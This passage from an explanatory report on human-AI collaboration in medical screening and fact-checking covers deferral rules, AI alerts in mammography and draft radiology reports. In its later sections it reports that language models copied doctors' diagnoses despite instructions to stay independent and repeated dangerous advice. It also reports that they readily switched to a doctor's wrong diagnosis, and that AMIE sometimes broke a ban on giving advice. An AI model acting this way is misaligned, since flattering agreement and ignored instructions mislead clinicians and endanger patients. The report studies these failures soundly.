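Under the same assumptions, the AITIC strategy would save about 21 hours of reading per 1,000 women and add about 7 hours of assessment, a net saving of about 14 hours. The real saving is probably smaller, because low-risk mammograms tend to be quicker to read and the readers keep the difficult cases.

### Sending on the uncertain cases

An AI's estimate that cancer is unlikely may be unreliable. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands built a system that estimates the probability of cancer in each examination and measures how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the examination, whatever the probability; otherwise, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the study,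 which applied this rule to 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht.

The researchers tried eight measures of uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region in the images. For a probability *p*, entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. A region with a 2% probability has an entropy of 0.14, and one with a 95% probability has 0.29. In effect, people review the regions with probabilities near the middle of the scale, and the AI handles the rest.

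The team used half of the examinations to choose the two thresholds and the other half to test them. The AI's predictions counted as certain in 38.1% of the test cases. Combining those predictions with the radiologists' original decisions on the rest found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000. Standard double reading had found 6.7 and recalled 23.9. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* also reports that if the AI had decided every case at a setting that preserved cancer detection, it would have recalled 52.8 per 1,000.

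The uncertainty measure separated better predictions from worse ones, with an AUC of 0.96 where the AI was certain and 0.87 where it was not. Only one cancer that screening had found would have been missed because the AI was certain but wrong. It was an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, in a 52-year-old woman whose first reader had also judged the mammogram normal.

For comparison, the researchers also tested a rule that ignored uncertainty and sent only the highest-scoring examinations to two radiologists. To match the results of double reading, it had to send the radiologists 91.1% of all examinations. The comparison somewhat favours the uncertainty rule, because that rule also let the AI recall women by itself, which could make up for cancers missed among the cleared cases. Under the uncertainty rule, the AI alone would have made 19% of the recalls.

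Verboom said that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and that it may be more acceptable for radiologists to review the AI's recalls as well as its uncertain cases. This would add little work, because the AI's recalls make up only about 4.5 in every 1,000 examinations (19 per cent of 23.7). Over a third of all women would still be sent home without a human reading.

The study used data from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. The radiologists had made their decisions years earlier, before any triage, so the study could not show how they would read if they knew that the AI was uncertain about every case they saw. Younger women with dense breasts were also more likely to have uncertain results, so the rule would distribute human attention unevenly, in their favour.

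### When a human improves on the AI

All of these rules assume that people do better than the AI on the cases they receive. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; last revised August 2026) derives a rule that tests this assumption directly. It applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true.

Suppose a calibrated AI gives a statement a probability *x* of being true. If the AI decides alone, it should choose "true" when *x* is above one half and "false" when it is below. Its chance of being right is then max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing *x*, using whatever else they know or can find out. The best available accuracy for that statement is

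*W*(*x*) = max{*V*(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*}.

The whole system's accuracy is the average of these values over all statements, so making the better choice at each *x* maximises it. The AI should decide wherever max(*x*, 1 − *x*) exceeds *V*(*x*), and a person should decide everything else.

In an invented example, the AI alone is right 90% of the time at *x* = 0.9, but people who see "90%" are right only 84% of the time because they sometimes overrule it wrongly, so the AI should decide. At *x* = 0.55, the AI is right 55% of the time and people are right 63% of the time, so people should decide. With 100 statements of each sort, people deciding everything would get 147 right, the AI deciding everything would get 145, and splitting the work would get 90 + 63 = 153.

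A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI after seeing its answer, since they could always copy it. Under this rule, automation improves accuracy only where people use the AI's answer poorly.

The derivation depends on *V*(*x*) staying the same when the routing rule changes. That would fail if the person and the AI had exactly the same evidence. Suppose half the statements in a group are true and half are false, and the AI knows for certain which are which, but people see only the group's average of 50%. Someone with the AI's knowledge would judge every statement correctly. In a second group, where the AI's assessment of each statement really was 50%, the same person would see the same number but get only half right.

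The rule in this form also treats all errors as equal, which does not suit cancer screening. Clearing a woman with a 10% chance of cancer is the more accurate decision, because it is right nine times out of ten. But if a missed cancer is as bad as 100 false recalls, clearing her has an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10 false recalls, compared with 0.9 for recalling her. Agarwal and colleagues allow for other goals like this, provided that *V* measures the same goal. A screening service would also need scores that work as probabilities, which the Google system in London did not provide.

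### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements from a database of claims about Wikipedia content were true. For each statement, they saw the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance at another prize. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access. The researchers took the probability it assigned to "true" rather than "false" as its next word, sorted these scores into 200 bins, and replaced each score with the actual share of true statements in its bin.

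On average, people with the AI's help were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But the gap varied widely between cases. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow the AI, mainly because they were too confident in their own judgement.

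The researchers used these results to design and predict the performance of several policies, and then tested five on new participants in September 2024.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides where confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides where confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
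| People decide everything and see its probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results, which is good support for the method. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think the statements the AI is confident about are also slightly easier for people.

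Sorting the statements produced nearly all of the benefit of the best policy. Once the AI had decided the confident cases, showing people its probability for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. It also saved no time. Averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided, people spent 20 seconds per statement when they saw the AI's probability for their share and 16 seconds when they did not. People who saw the AI's probability and decided every statement themselves spent about 45 seconds per statement and were less accurate.

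In this experiment, people added value by working separately on the right cases, which fits poorly with the idea that a human adds value by integrating the AI's result with other evidence. However, the participants were amateurs who spent less than a minute on most statements, and when the AI was unsure, it gave them only a probability near 50%, which carries little information. A specialist who receives a marked image or a list of diagnoses has more to work with.

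The researchers then estimated what better AI would change, using 5,000 of the statements and the human results they already had. GPT-5.6 Sol was a leading model in mid-2026.

| AI | AI alone | People decide everything and see its probability | Best split | Share that people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
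| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

When Sol searches the web, the best collaboration barely beats full automation. People would still decide about one statement in seven, but mostly near the edges of the range where they have an advantage, so their help adds little accuracy. Having them decide everything would lower accuracy by more than three points.

The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from Sol just as they did to one from GPT-4o. They might trust a famous and more capable system more, or check it less. Sol may also be better than the table suggests, because 12 of the 20 supposed errors that the researchers examined involved a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database.

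### Learning when to defer

The rule with *V*(*x*) uses only the AI's probability. A more flexible approach, called learning to defer, trains a system to decide from the whole case whether to answer it or pass it to an expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces this approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, who trained the predictor and the deferral rule together. Joint training lets the predictor specialise in the cases it will keep.

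The basic condition appears in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026). Let *h*(*x*) be the system's answer for a case with features *x*, *M* the expert's answer, *Y* the truth, and *ℓ* the loss from a wrong answer. If consulting the expert costs β, the system should do so when

E[*ℓ*(*h*(*x*), *Y*) | *x*] − E[*ℓ*(*M*, *Y*) | *x*] > β.

Suppose the AI is wrong 30% of the time on one type of case and the expert 20%. Deferring to the expert prevents one error in every ten such cases, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a consultation is less than a tenth of the penalty for an error. If consulting carries no penalty and all errors count equally, the system picks whoever is more likely to be right, as in the rule from the fact-checking study. But here *x* can include any feature of the case. A deferral rule for mammograms could learn to send images with surgical scars to a radiologist because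 the AI is often confidently wrong about them, even though the AI's scores suggest no doubt.

In the standard version, the expert's answer becomes the final answer unchanged. This is delegation, and it does not cover an expert who weighs the AI's assessment against other evidence. The method also usually takes the expert's accuracy as given, and Agarwal and colleagues show why this can mislead. From the accuracy of unaided people, they would have predicted that participants with three rough probabilities would be right on 61% of the statements the AI rated as likely to be false and 74% of those it rated as likely to be true. Participants were actually right on 73% and 78%, because they changed their answers when they saw the AI's assessment.

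Collecting enough data is also difficult. To learn which cases an expert handles better, the system needs the expert's answers on many training cases, including the kinds it will later handle alone. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) presents algorithms that need fewer expert answers during training while keeping performance high. In live use, the system receives human answers only for the cases it defers, often after a delay. If it wrongly handles a whole type of case alone, it may never collect the evidence needed to correct the mistake.

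### When experts are scarce

So far, a case has gone to a human whenever the human was likely to do better than the AI. When there are too few experts, some of those cases have to stay with the AI. Choosing the cases on which the AI is least certain can waste the experts' time.

Experts with limited time should take the cases in which they improve most on the AI. Suppose there are 100 cases of type A, where the AI is right 52% of the time and an expert 58%, and 100 of type B, where the AI is right 70% of the time and an expert 85%. The experts have time for 100 cases. If they take type A, where the AI is less certain, 58 + 70 = 128 answers are correct. If they take type B, 52 + 85 = 137 are correct. Choosing cases this way amounts to raising β until the number of deferred cases fits the time available.

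The time each case takes can reverse the order. If a type B case takes five minutes and a type A case takes one, 100 minutes of expert time adds three correct answers if spent on type B and six if spent on type A. When cases take different amounts of time, gain per minute is the measure to use.

A daily limit is simpler than a queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* considers a language model that sends uncertain answers to a limited group of reviewers, with a penalty for deferring that grows with the number of cases already waiting. An answer that would get a human check on a quiet morning might therefore not get one on a busy afternoon. This is efficient on average but hard to explain to the person whose case fell in the afternoon. In breast screening, where the first human read in London took about two days anyway, a short queue is less of a problem than it would be for an emergency scan.

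Adding experts can change which cases they should see. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) studies AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as repairing software, and can ask a specialist to find the cause when something fails. If specialists are scarce, it may be best to ask as soon as one is free, because none may be available later. With more specialists, it may be better for the agent to try a repair first and ask only if that fails. A larger team can therefore spend fewer hours on diagnosis.

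One study tested a rule that puts a charge on each unit of expert time, using data on 177 software defects and a simulated queue. Compared with fully automated repair, the rule raised the share of tasks completed on time by 3.27 percentage points. Net value rose by 1.85%, but that gain was uncertain across software projects. The results also suggest that an organisation should not plan its staffing from past requests alone, because the number of requests the system made depended partly on how many experts were available at the time.

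## What the human receives, and when

A case that reaches an expert comes with some version of the AI's result. The system's designers choose what form the result takes and when the expert sees it. A radiologist might get a box on an image before starting to read, or a warning only after calling the image normal. These choices affect how easily the expert can check the AI's work, and whether the expert has already formed a separate opinion to compare with it.

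### What each format shows and hides

| Format | What the expert can check | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether they agree | How close the case was to the operating point, and why |
| Score | How suspicious the case is compared with others | How often cases with that score turn out positive, and why this one got it |
| Probability | Over many cases, whether the figures match the results | The reason for the figure |
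| Marks on an image | Whether the marked spot looks abnormal | Often the strength of the suspicion, and anything left unmarked |
| Ranked list of diagnoses | Whether each diagnosis fits the patient | How far apart the ranks are, and what just missed the list |
| Draft report | Each statement, against the image | Findings the AI left out, and often how uncertain the others are |

A yes-or-no answer is the quickest to use but the hardest to question, because it makes borderline and clear cases look the same. A score separates them, but a reader who sees "8 out of 10" still needs to know what share of cases with an 8 have the disease. A calibrated probability gives that share, so it is the easiest format to combine with other evidence. The exact figure may matter little, since people in the fact-checking experiment did about as well when they saw one of three rough probabilities instead.

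Marks show the expert where to look, but dismissing a false mark takes experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false marks led inexperienced readers to rate only 23% of brain scans as unremarkable, down from 63%, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

A draft report contains the most to check. A false statement directs the radiologist to a place on the image, but finding an omission means reading the whole image as if there were no draft. Highlighting can make omissions even harder to notice. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) used a program that highlighted every passage reporting something abnormal, whether or not it was correct. If the AI missed a tumour, the sentence describing that area as clear would therefore not be highlighted.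 The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that fluent text may convey more confidence than the AI's output warrants, although none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

### Before, after or only on disagreement

Showing the AI's result before the expert looks can save time. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI reduced the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All of the time saved came from X-rays on which the AI had found nothing.

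The main objection to showing the AI's result first is anchoring, in which a first opinion influences later judgements. A radiologist who starts from the AI's "normal" may search less carefully, and nobody else is likely to notice a miss in the images that save the most time. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a test with 60 mammograms in which radiologists had 32% higher sensitivity without AI than with it in the cases where the AI had missed something.

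People may resist a machine's opinion more than a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who came after an AI first reader with those who came after a human one. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen threshold it raised more false alarms than the human first readers.

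If the expert commits to a view before seeing the AI's result, anchoring cannot affect that view, and a hospital can later see what the AI changed. The FDA required this order for early mammography software. However, it takes longer, because the expert does a full reading and then has to reconsider it.

Showing the AI's result only when it disagrees with the radiologist avoids most of that extra work, because radiologists work undisturbed in the great majority of cases. ESR's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes software that compares finished reports with the X-rays to find anything the radiologist missed. In about 25 of 25,104 X-rays (0.1%), it flagged a clinically relevant missed finding that was then confirmed. However, radiologists also learn something from the absence of a warning, and over time they may come to rely on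 the software to catch their mistakes. A system that warns only of possible misses also doesn't catch radiologists' false alarms.

### A late alert in German screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, the largest study of disclosure on disagreement. PRAIM covered 463,094 women screened at 12 sites in Germany's national programme between July 2021 and February 2023. In that programme, two radiologists read each examination, and a consensus conference follows if either finds it suspicious.

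The AI system comes from the company Vara, where some of the researchers work, and uses two models. One, tuned to miss few cancers, tags roughly 60% of examinations as "normal". The radiologist sees this tag in the worklist before opening the images. The other model, tuned to raise few false alarms, picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads these without marks. If the radiologist calls one unsuspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert. The remaining examinations, nearly 40%, get neither a tag nor an alert.

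The radiologist therefore sees the tag before reading the examination, while the alert appears only after the radiologist disagrees with the AI. A radiologist who sees no tag knows that the AI was not confident the examination was normal.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert worked as follows.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
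| A radiologist called it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman was recalled | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Alerts interrupted the reading of fewer than one examination in 100, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers diagnosed after alerts. This may be slightly overstated, since the other reader could have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

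The evidence on the "normal" tags is harder to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist used Vara's software for the reading, radiologists found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the AI also rated normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. The tag may have made readers less attentive, but the numbers are small, and the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of these women, which careless reading would not produce. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for those the AI rated highly suspicious. The researchers could not measure reading times without AI, so the tagged examinations may have been quicker to read partly because their images were easier.

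The comparison between the two groups depends heavily on a statistical adjustment.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's software, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers did. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in Vara's software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual program had a better zoom function and made consensus conferences easier. This left the comparison group with a disproportionately large share of suspicious examinations.

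When the researchers learned of this, they changed their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given the radiologists involved and the AI's "normal" rating, and gave the most weight to examinations where the chance was about even. After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). In a test with a placebo in place of the AI, they found almost no difference, as they should have, although the margin of error was about ten percentage points either way.

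The higher detection rate is the more reliable result because it appears with and without the adjustment. The alerts also support it without a comparison between groups, since the 204 cancers linked to them among 260,739 women amount to 0.8 per 1,000, most of the adjusted gain. The finding that AI did not increase recalls is weaker because it depends entirely on the statistical model. Without the adjustment, recalls were 16% higher with AI.

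More than half of the extra cancers were early cancers confined to the milk ducts (1.4 against 0.8 per 1,000), some of which might never have caused harm. The difference in invasive cancers (5.2 against 4.8 per 1,000) could be due to chance. Finding out whether the AI reduced interval cancers will take two to three years of follow-up.

### A language model before or after the doctor

Vara's system analyses the images without access to the radiologist's opinion. But a doctor can type an opinion into a language model, so the order of work can affect the AI as well as the human.

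Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Doctors in the AI-first group pasted in the case and could use the model from the start. The model offered five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. Doctors had to give only three of each, but the researchers wanted the longer lists to broaden their thinking. Doctors in the AI-second group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted in the case and their answers, received the model's analysis and a comparison of the two views, and could revise their answers.

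| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI second | 82% |
| Doctors with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, as could the AI-first group's slightly shorter time per case (631 seconds against 688). The AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so some of its improvement may have come from looking at the case twice. After doctors in that group saw the AI's analysis, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

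Neither group did better than the AI alone, which had the same written case as the doctors.

The researchers also noticed that the model was copying the doctors. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, yet in a sample of 29 AI-second cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model had not seen a doctor's answers, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. A language model generates its analysis from all the text it is given, including any part it is told to ignore. A doctor who then sees the model agree may mistake a repetition of their own diagnoses for an independent second opinion.

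### When the doctor's opinion steers the model

Some of the same researchers later measured how much this matters. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight language models. Each version received every case in three forms: alone, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and with misleading input. The misleading input left out the correct diagnosis, and it recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them dangerous. The researchers ran every combination 20 times.

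The expert's input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The misleading input lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, though the drop ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. These averages don't show that sharing an opinion does more good than harm, because the expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis. A model could improve its score by copying it, and a doctor who already has the right diagnosis gains little from reading it again.

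The models also repeated dangerous advice. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average share repeated across all models from 32% to 5%, and preserved 73% of the expert's helpful steps. In tests on three models, telling the model "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered the diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. But GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous steps.

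A model that resists bad arguments may also resist good ones. When GPT-4o had the wrong diagnosis and a simulated doctor argued for the right one, it always switched. When it had the right diagnosis and the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering switched about 27% of the time when the doctor was right and 6% when the doctor was wrong. GPT-4o would therefore be of little use for catching a doctor's mistakes, while GPT-5 would often keep a wrong diagnosis even when the doctor argued for the right one. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

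When a model agrees too readily, Lopez and colleagues advise getting its diagnoses before entering any human reasoning. This keeps the doctor's opinion from influencing the model, but a doctor who reads the model's answer before forming their own opinion may anchor on it. To keep both opinions independent, a clinic could run the model on the case alone and store its answer, have the doctor record a diagnosis, and then show each the other's answer. Some doctors in the AI-second group did this by accident when they pasted in the case without their answers.

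Such a procedure requires the doctor to spend time on a full, unaided assessment. It also can't remove opinions already in the case file. If a colleague has written "suspected pneumonia" in the referral, both the doctor and the model start from that guess.

### Draft reports

A draft saves time largely because the radiologist doesn't write the report from scratch, so the radiologist gives up some of this independence for speed. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied drafts in routine care at Northwestern University's 12-hospital health system. It compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with an AI draft and 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported earlier without one. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues,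 2026), junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals reported on 296 patients, with one radiologist using a draft and another working without it. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) gives reported times for CT scans, and Acosta and colleagues timed three readers on 20 chest CTs.

| Study | Time without draft | Time with draft | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, X-rays | 189 seconds | 160 seconds | 15.5% |
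| Bai and colleagues, chest X-rays | 148 seconds | 121 seconds | 18.3% |
| *NV-Reason-CT*, CT scans | 26.3 minutes | 13.1 minutes | 50% |
| Acosta and colleagues, chest CTs | 573 seconds | 435 seconds | 24% |

The benefit varies from person to person. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, one radiologist wrote reports 27% faster with AI and another 11% faster, while a third was 9% slower. Only the 27% gain was clearly more than chance.

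Unedited AI drafts contain somewhat more errors than radiologists' own reports. Radiologists who reviewed both for *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) found an average of 0.29 errors per draft and 0.22 per human report. For critical errors, the averages were 0.06 and 0.03. An editor would therefore need to catch about three critical errors in every 100 drafts to match the radiologists' own reports.

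The study at Northwestern suggests that radiologists can do this. Colleagues who reviewed 800 of the reports, without knowing which had started as AI drafts, found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports with drafts and 16 of those without. They also edited the drafts heavily, with changes equal to 31% of the draft's words for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays. But the radiologists chose when to use a draft, and corrections count only the errors that someone noticed.

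Acosta and colleagues directly tested whether readers catch errors by planting one to three mistakes in half of their drafts. The finished reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 when readers started from a standard template. The study had only three readers and 59 reports, so that difference could easily be due to chance, and the results don't show that readers reliably catch planted errors. Several of the researchers worked for Rajpurkar's company, a2z Radiology AI.

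The most favourable figures come from Aidoc's preliminary evaluation of First Read. According to Imaging Technology News, reviewers found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with the system and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. If independent studies confirm this, drafts would improve accuracy as well as speed. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that the chest X-ray version of First Read has received this designation from the FDA. The designation is meant to speed up review and does not authorise sale.

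People may become less careful when editing AI drafts. In a study of five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays, described in Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the share of drafts that radiologists approved without changes rose over time. The researchers took this as a sign of growing confidence, but unless the drafts were improving, it could equally mean that the radiologists were checking less.

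### When the AI takes the patient's history

In the examples so far, the expert can go back to the image or the written case. If the AI also interviews the patient, it produces some of the evidence the doctor will use to check its conclusions.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested this with a version of AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system. The AI interviewed simulated patients but was not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It then sent a physician a note, possible diagnoses, a management plan and a draft message for the patient, all of which the physician reviewed later. Two comparison groups, one of primary care physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, took histories under the same rules.

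Across 60 scenarios, the AI's diagnoses and plans received higher ratings than those of either human group. Clinicians don't normally interview patients under a ban on giving advice, which limits what this proves. The AI kept to the ban 90% of the time. Nobody reliably asked about every warning symptom. The AI scored 64.2% on this measure, and the human groups scored 40.0% and 51.7%. A physician reading the note can question a doubtful diagnosis, but may not realise that the AI never asked about a symptom such as weight loss.

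*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) later tested AMIE in a real primary care clinic and gave the doctor more information. Patients chatted with the system by text before an urgent care visit, while another physician watched the conversation live to keep them safe. Before seeing the patient, the doctor received the full transcript, a summary and the list of possible diagnoses. The researchers withheld AMIE's management plan so that they could compare it with the doctor's. AMIE's diagnoses could still anchor the doctor, but the doctor could ask the patient about anything the transcript had left out.

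## How one expert combines the AI's result with their own evidence

An expert who receives an AI's result has to decide how far it should change their mind. In principle there is a right answer, which depends on how accurate the expert and the AI are and how much their evidence overlaps. Researchers can therefore compare what experts do with what they should do.

### Adding independent evidence

Suppose that half of all patients sent for a scan have the disease it checks for. A radiologist estimates one patient's chance of having it at 80%, and an AI using entirely separate evidence estimates it at 70%. The estimates are easiest to combine as odds, which are 4 to 1 and about 2.3 to 1. Multiplying them gives about 9.3 to 1, a probability of 90%, so the radiologist should be more confident than either estimate alone would justify.

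Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If *L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) is the log-odds of a probability *p*, the combined log-odds are

*L* = *L*<sub>H</sub> + *L*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>0</sub>,

where *L*<sub>H</sub> comes from the human, *L*<sub>A</sub> from the AI, and *L*<sub>0</sub> from how common the disease is before anyone looks at the case. Both opinions already include that starting rate, so it has to come off once. At a rate of 50%, *L*<sub>0</sub> is zero.

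In screening, the starting rate matters a great deal. Among the 10,000 women in the earlier example, the odds of cancer are 1 to 124. If a reader and an AI independently put a woman's chance at 5%, each has found evidence that multiplies her odds by about 6.5. Combined, the two pieces of evidence multiply her odds by about 43, which makes her chance of cancer 26%. A reader who takes the AI's 5% as confirmation of their own 5% would badly underestimate her risk.

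But if both opinions rest on the same bright spot in the same image, the AI's figure adds nothing and 5% is correct. Most real cases lie in between. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating the opinions as independent, which counts the shared evidence twice.

### A model of overlapping evidence

Six researchers at MIT and Northwestern University have turned this problem into a model. In the first version, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate the value of an AI's result on its own from its value to someone who already knows something. The second is

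*v*(A | H) = *v*(A, H) − *v*(H),

where *v* is the largest reduction in expected loss that a piece of information allows, H is the human's information and A is the AI's. An accurate AI that repeats what the doctor knows has a high value alone and almost none as an assistant. The reverse is also possible. If a clinic investigates only patients whose risk is above 20%, neither of the two 5% opinions above would lead to an investigation, but together they would. Assistance makes decisions worse when people lose more by misusing the AI's result than *v*(A | H) is worth.

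*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later version by the same team, gives exact formulas for yes-or-no questions. It treats evidence as a collection of cues, such as individual features of an image. The human and the AI each have some cues, and they may share a few or many.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | τ<sub>H</sub>, τ<sub>A</sub> | How informative the human's and the AI's cues are |
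| Evidence overlap | λ | The share of the AI's cues that the human already has |
| Awareness | α | How much of the overlap the human allows for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all) |
| Trust | β | How much of the weight that the human's beliefs justify actually goes to the AI; 1 is full weight |

Someone who works alone with capability τ is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the AI's result, the human multiplies their own log-odds by *w*<sub>H</sub> and the AI's by *w*<sub>A</sub>, adds the two, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. The weights are

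*w*<sub>H</sub> = (τ<sub>H</sub> − αλτ<sub>A</sub>) / (τ<sub>H</sub> − α²λ²τ<sub>A</sub>)

*w*<sub>A</sub> = βτ<sub>H</sub>(1 − αλ) / (τ<sub>H</sub> − α²λ²τ<sub>A</sub>),

and the accuracy of the result is

Φ( (*w*<sub>H</sub>τ<sub>H</sub> + *w*<sub>A</sub>τ<sub>A</sub>) / √(2(*w*<sub>H</sub>²τ<sub>H</sub> + *w*<sub>A</sub>²τ<sub>A</sub> + 2*w*<sub>H</sub>*w*<sub>A</sub>τ<sub>A</sub>λ)) ).

The last term under the square root is the penalty for double counting. An ideal expert has α = 1 and β = 1. An expert who ignores the overlap completely has α = 0, so the weights become 1 and β. With full trust (β = 1), this expert adds the two log-odds.

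Suppose the human alone is right 80% of the time and the AI alone 70%. The capabilities are then about 1.42 and 0.55, and the formulas give these accuracies:

| How the expert combines the evidence | Overlap 0.2 | Overlap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Adds the two log-odds | 82.7% | 79.5% |
| Adds them, but gives the AI a weight of 0.285 | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Uses the ideal weights | 82.7% | 80.2% |

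At an overlap of 0.2, simple addition is less than a tenth of a percentage point less accurate than the ideal. At 0.8, it makes the expert slightly less accurate than working without the AI, because most of what the AI contributes is evidence the expert has already used. Even the ideal expert gains only 0.2 points from the AI at that overlap. With these accuracies, addition lowers the expert's accuracy when the overlap is above about 0.69.

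The third row shows that giving the AI little weight can make up for being unaware of the problem. At high overlap, such an expert does as well as the ideal expert, to the nearest tenth of a point. At low overlap, the same caution makes the expert about one point worse. The right amount of trust in an AI therefore depends on how much of its evidence is new.

### When the team, the human or the AI does best

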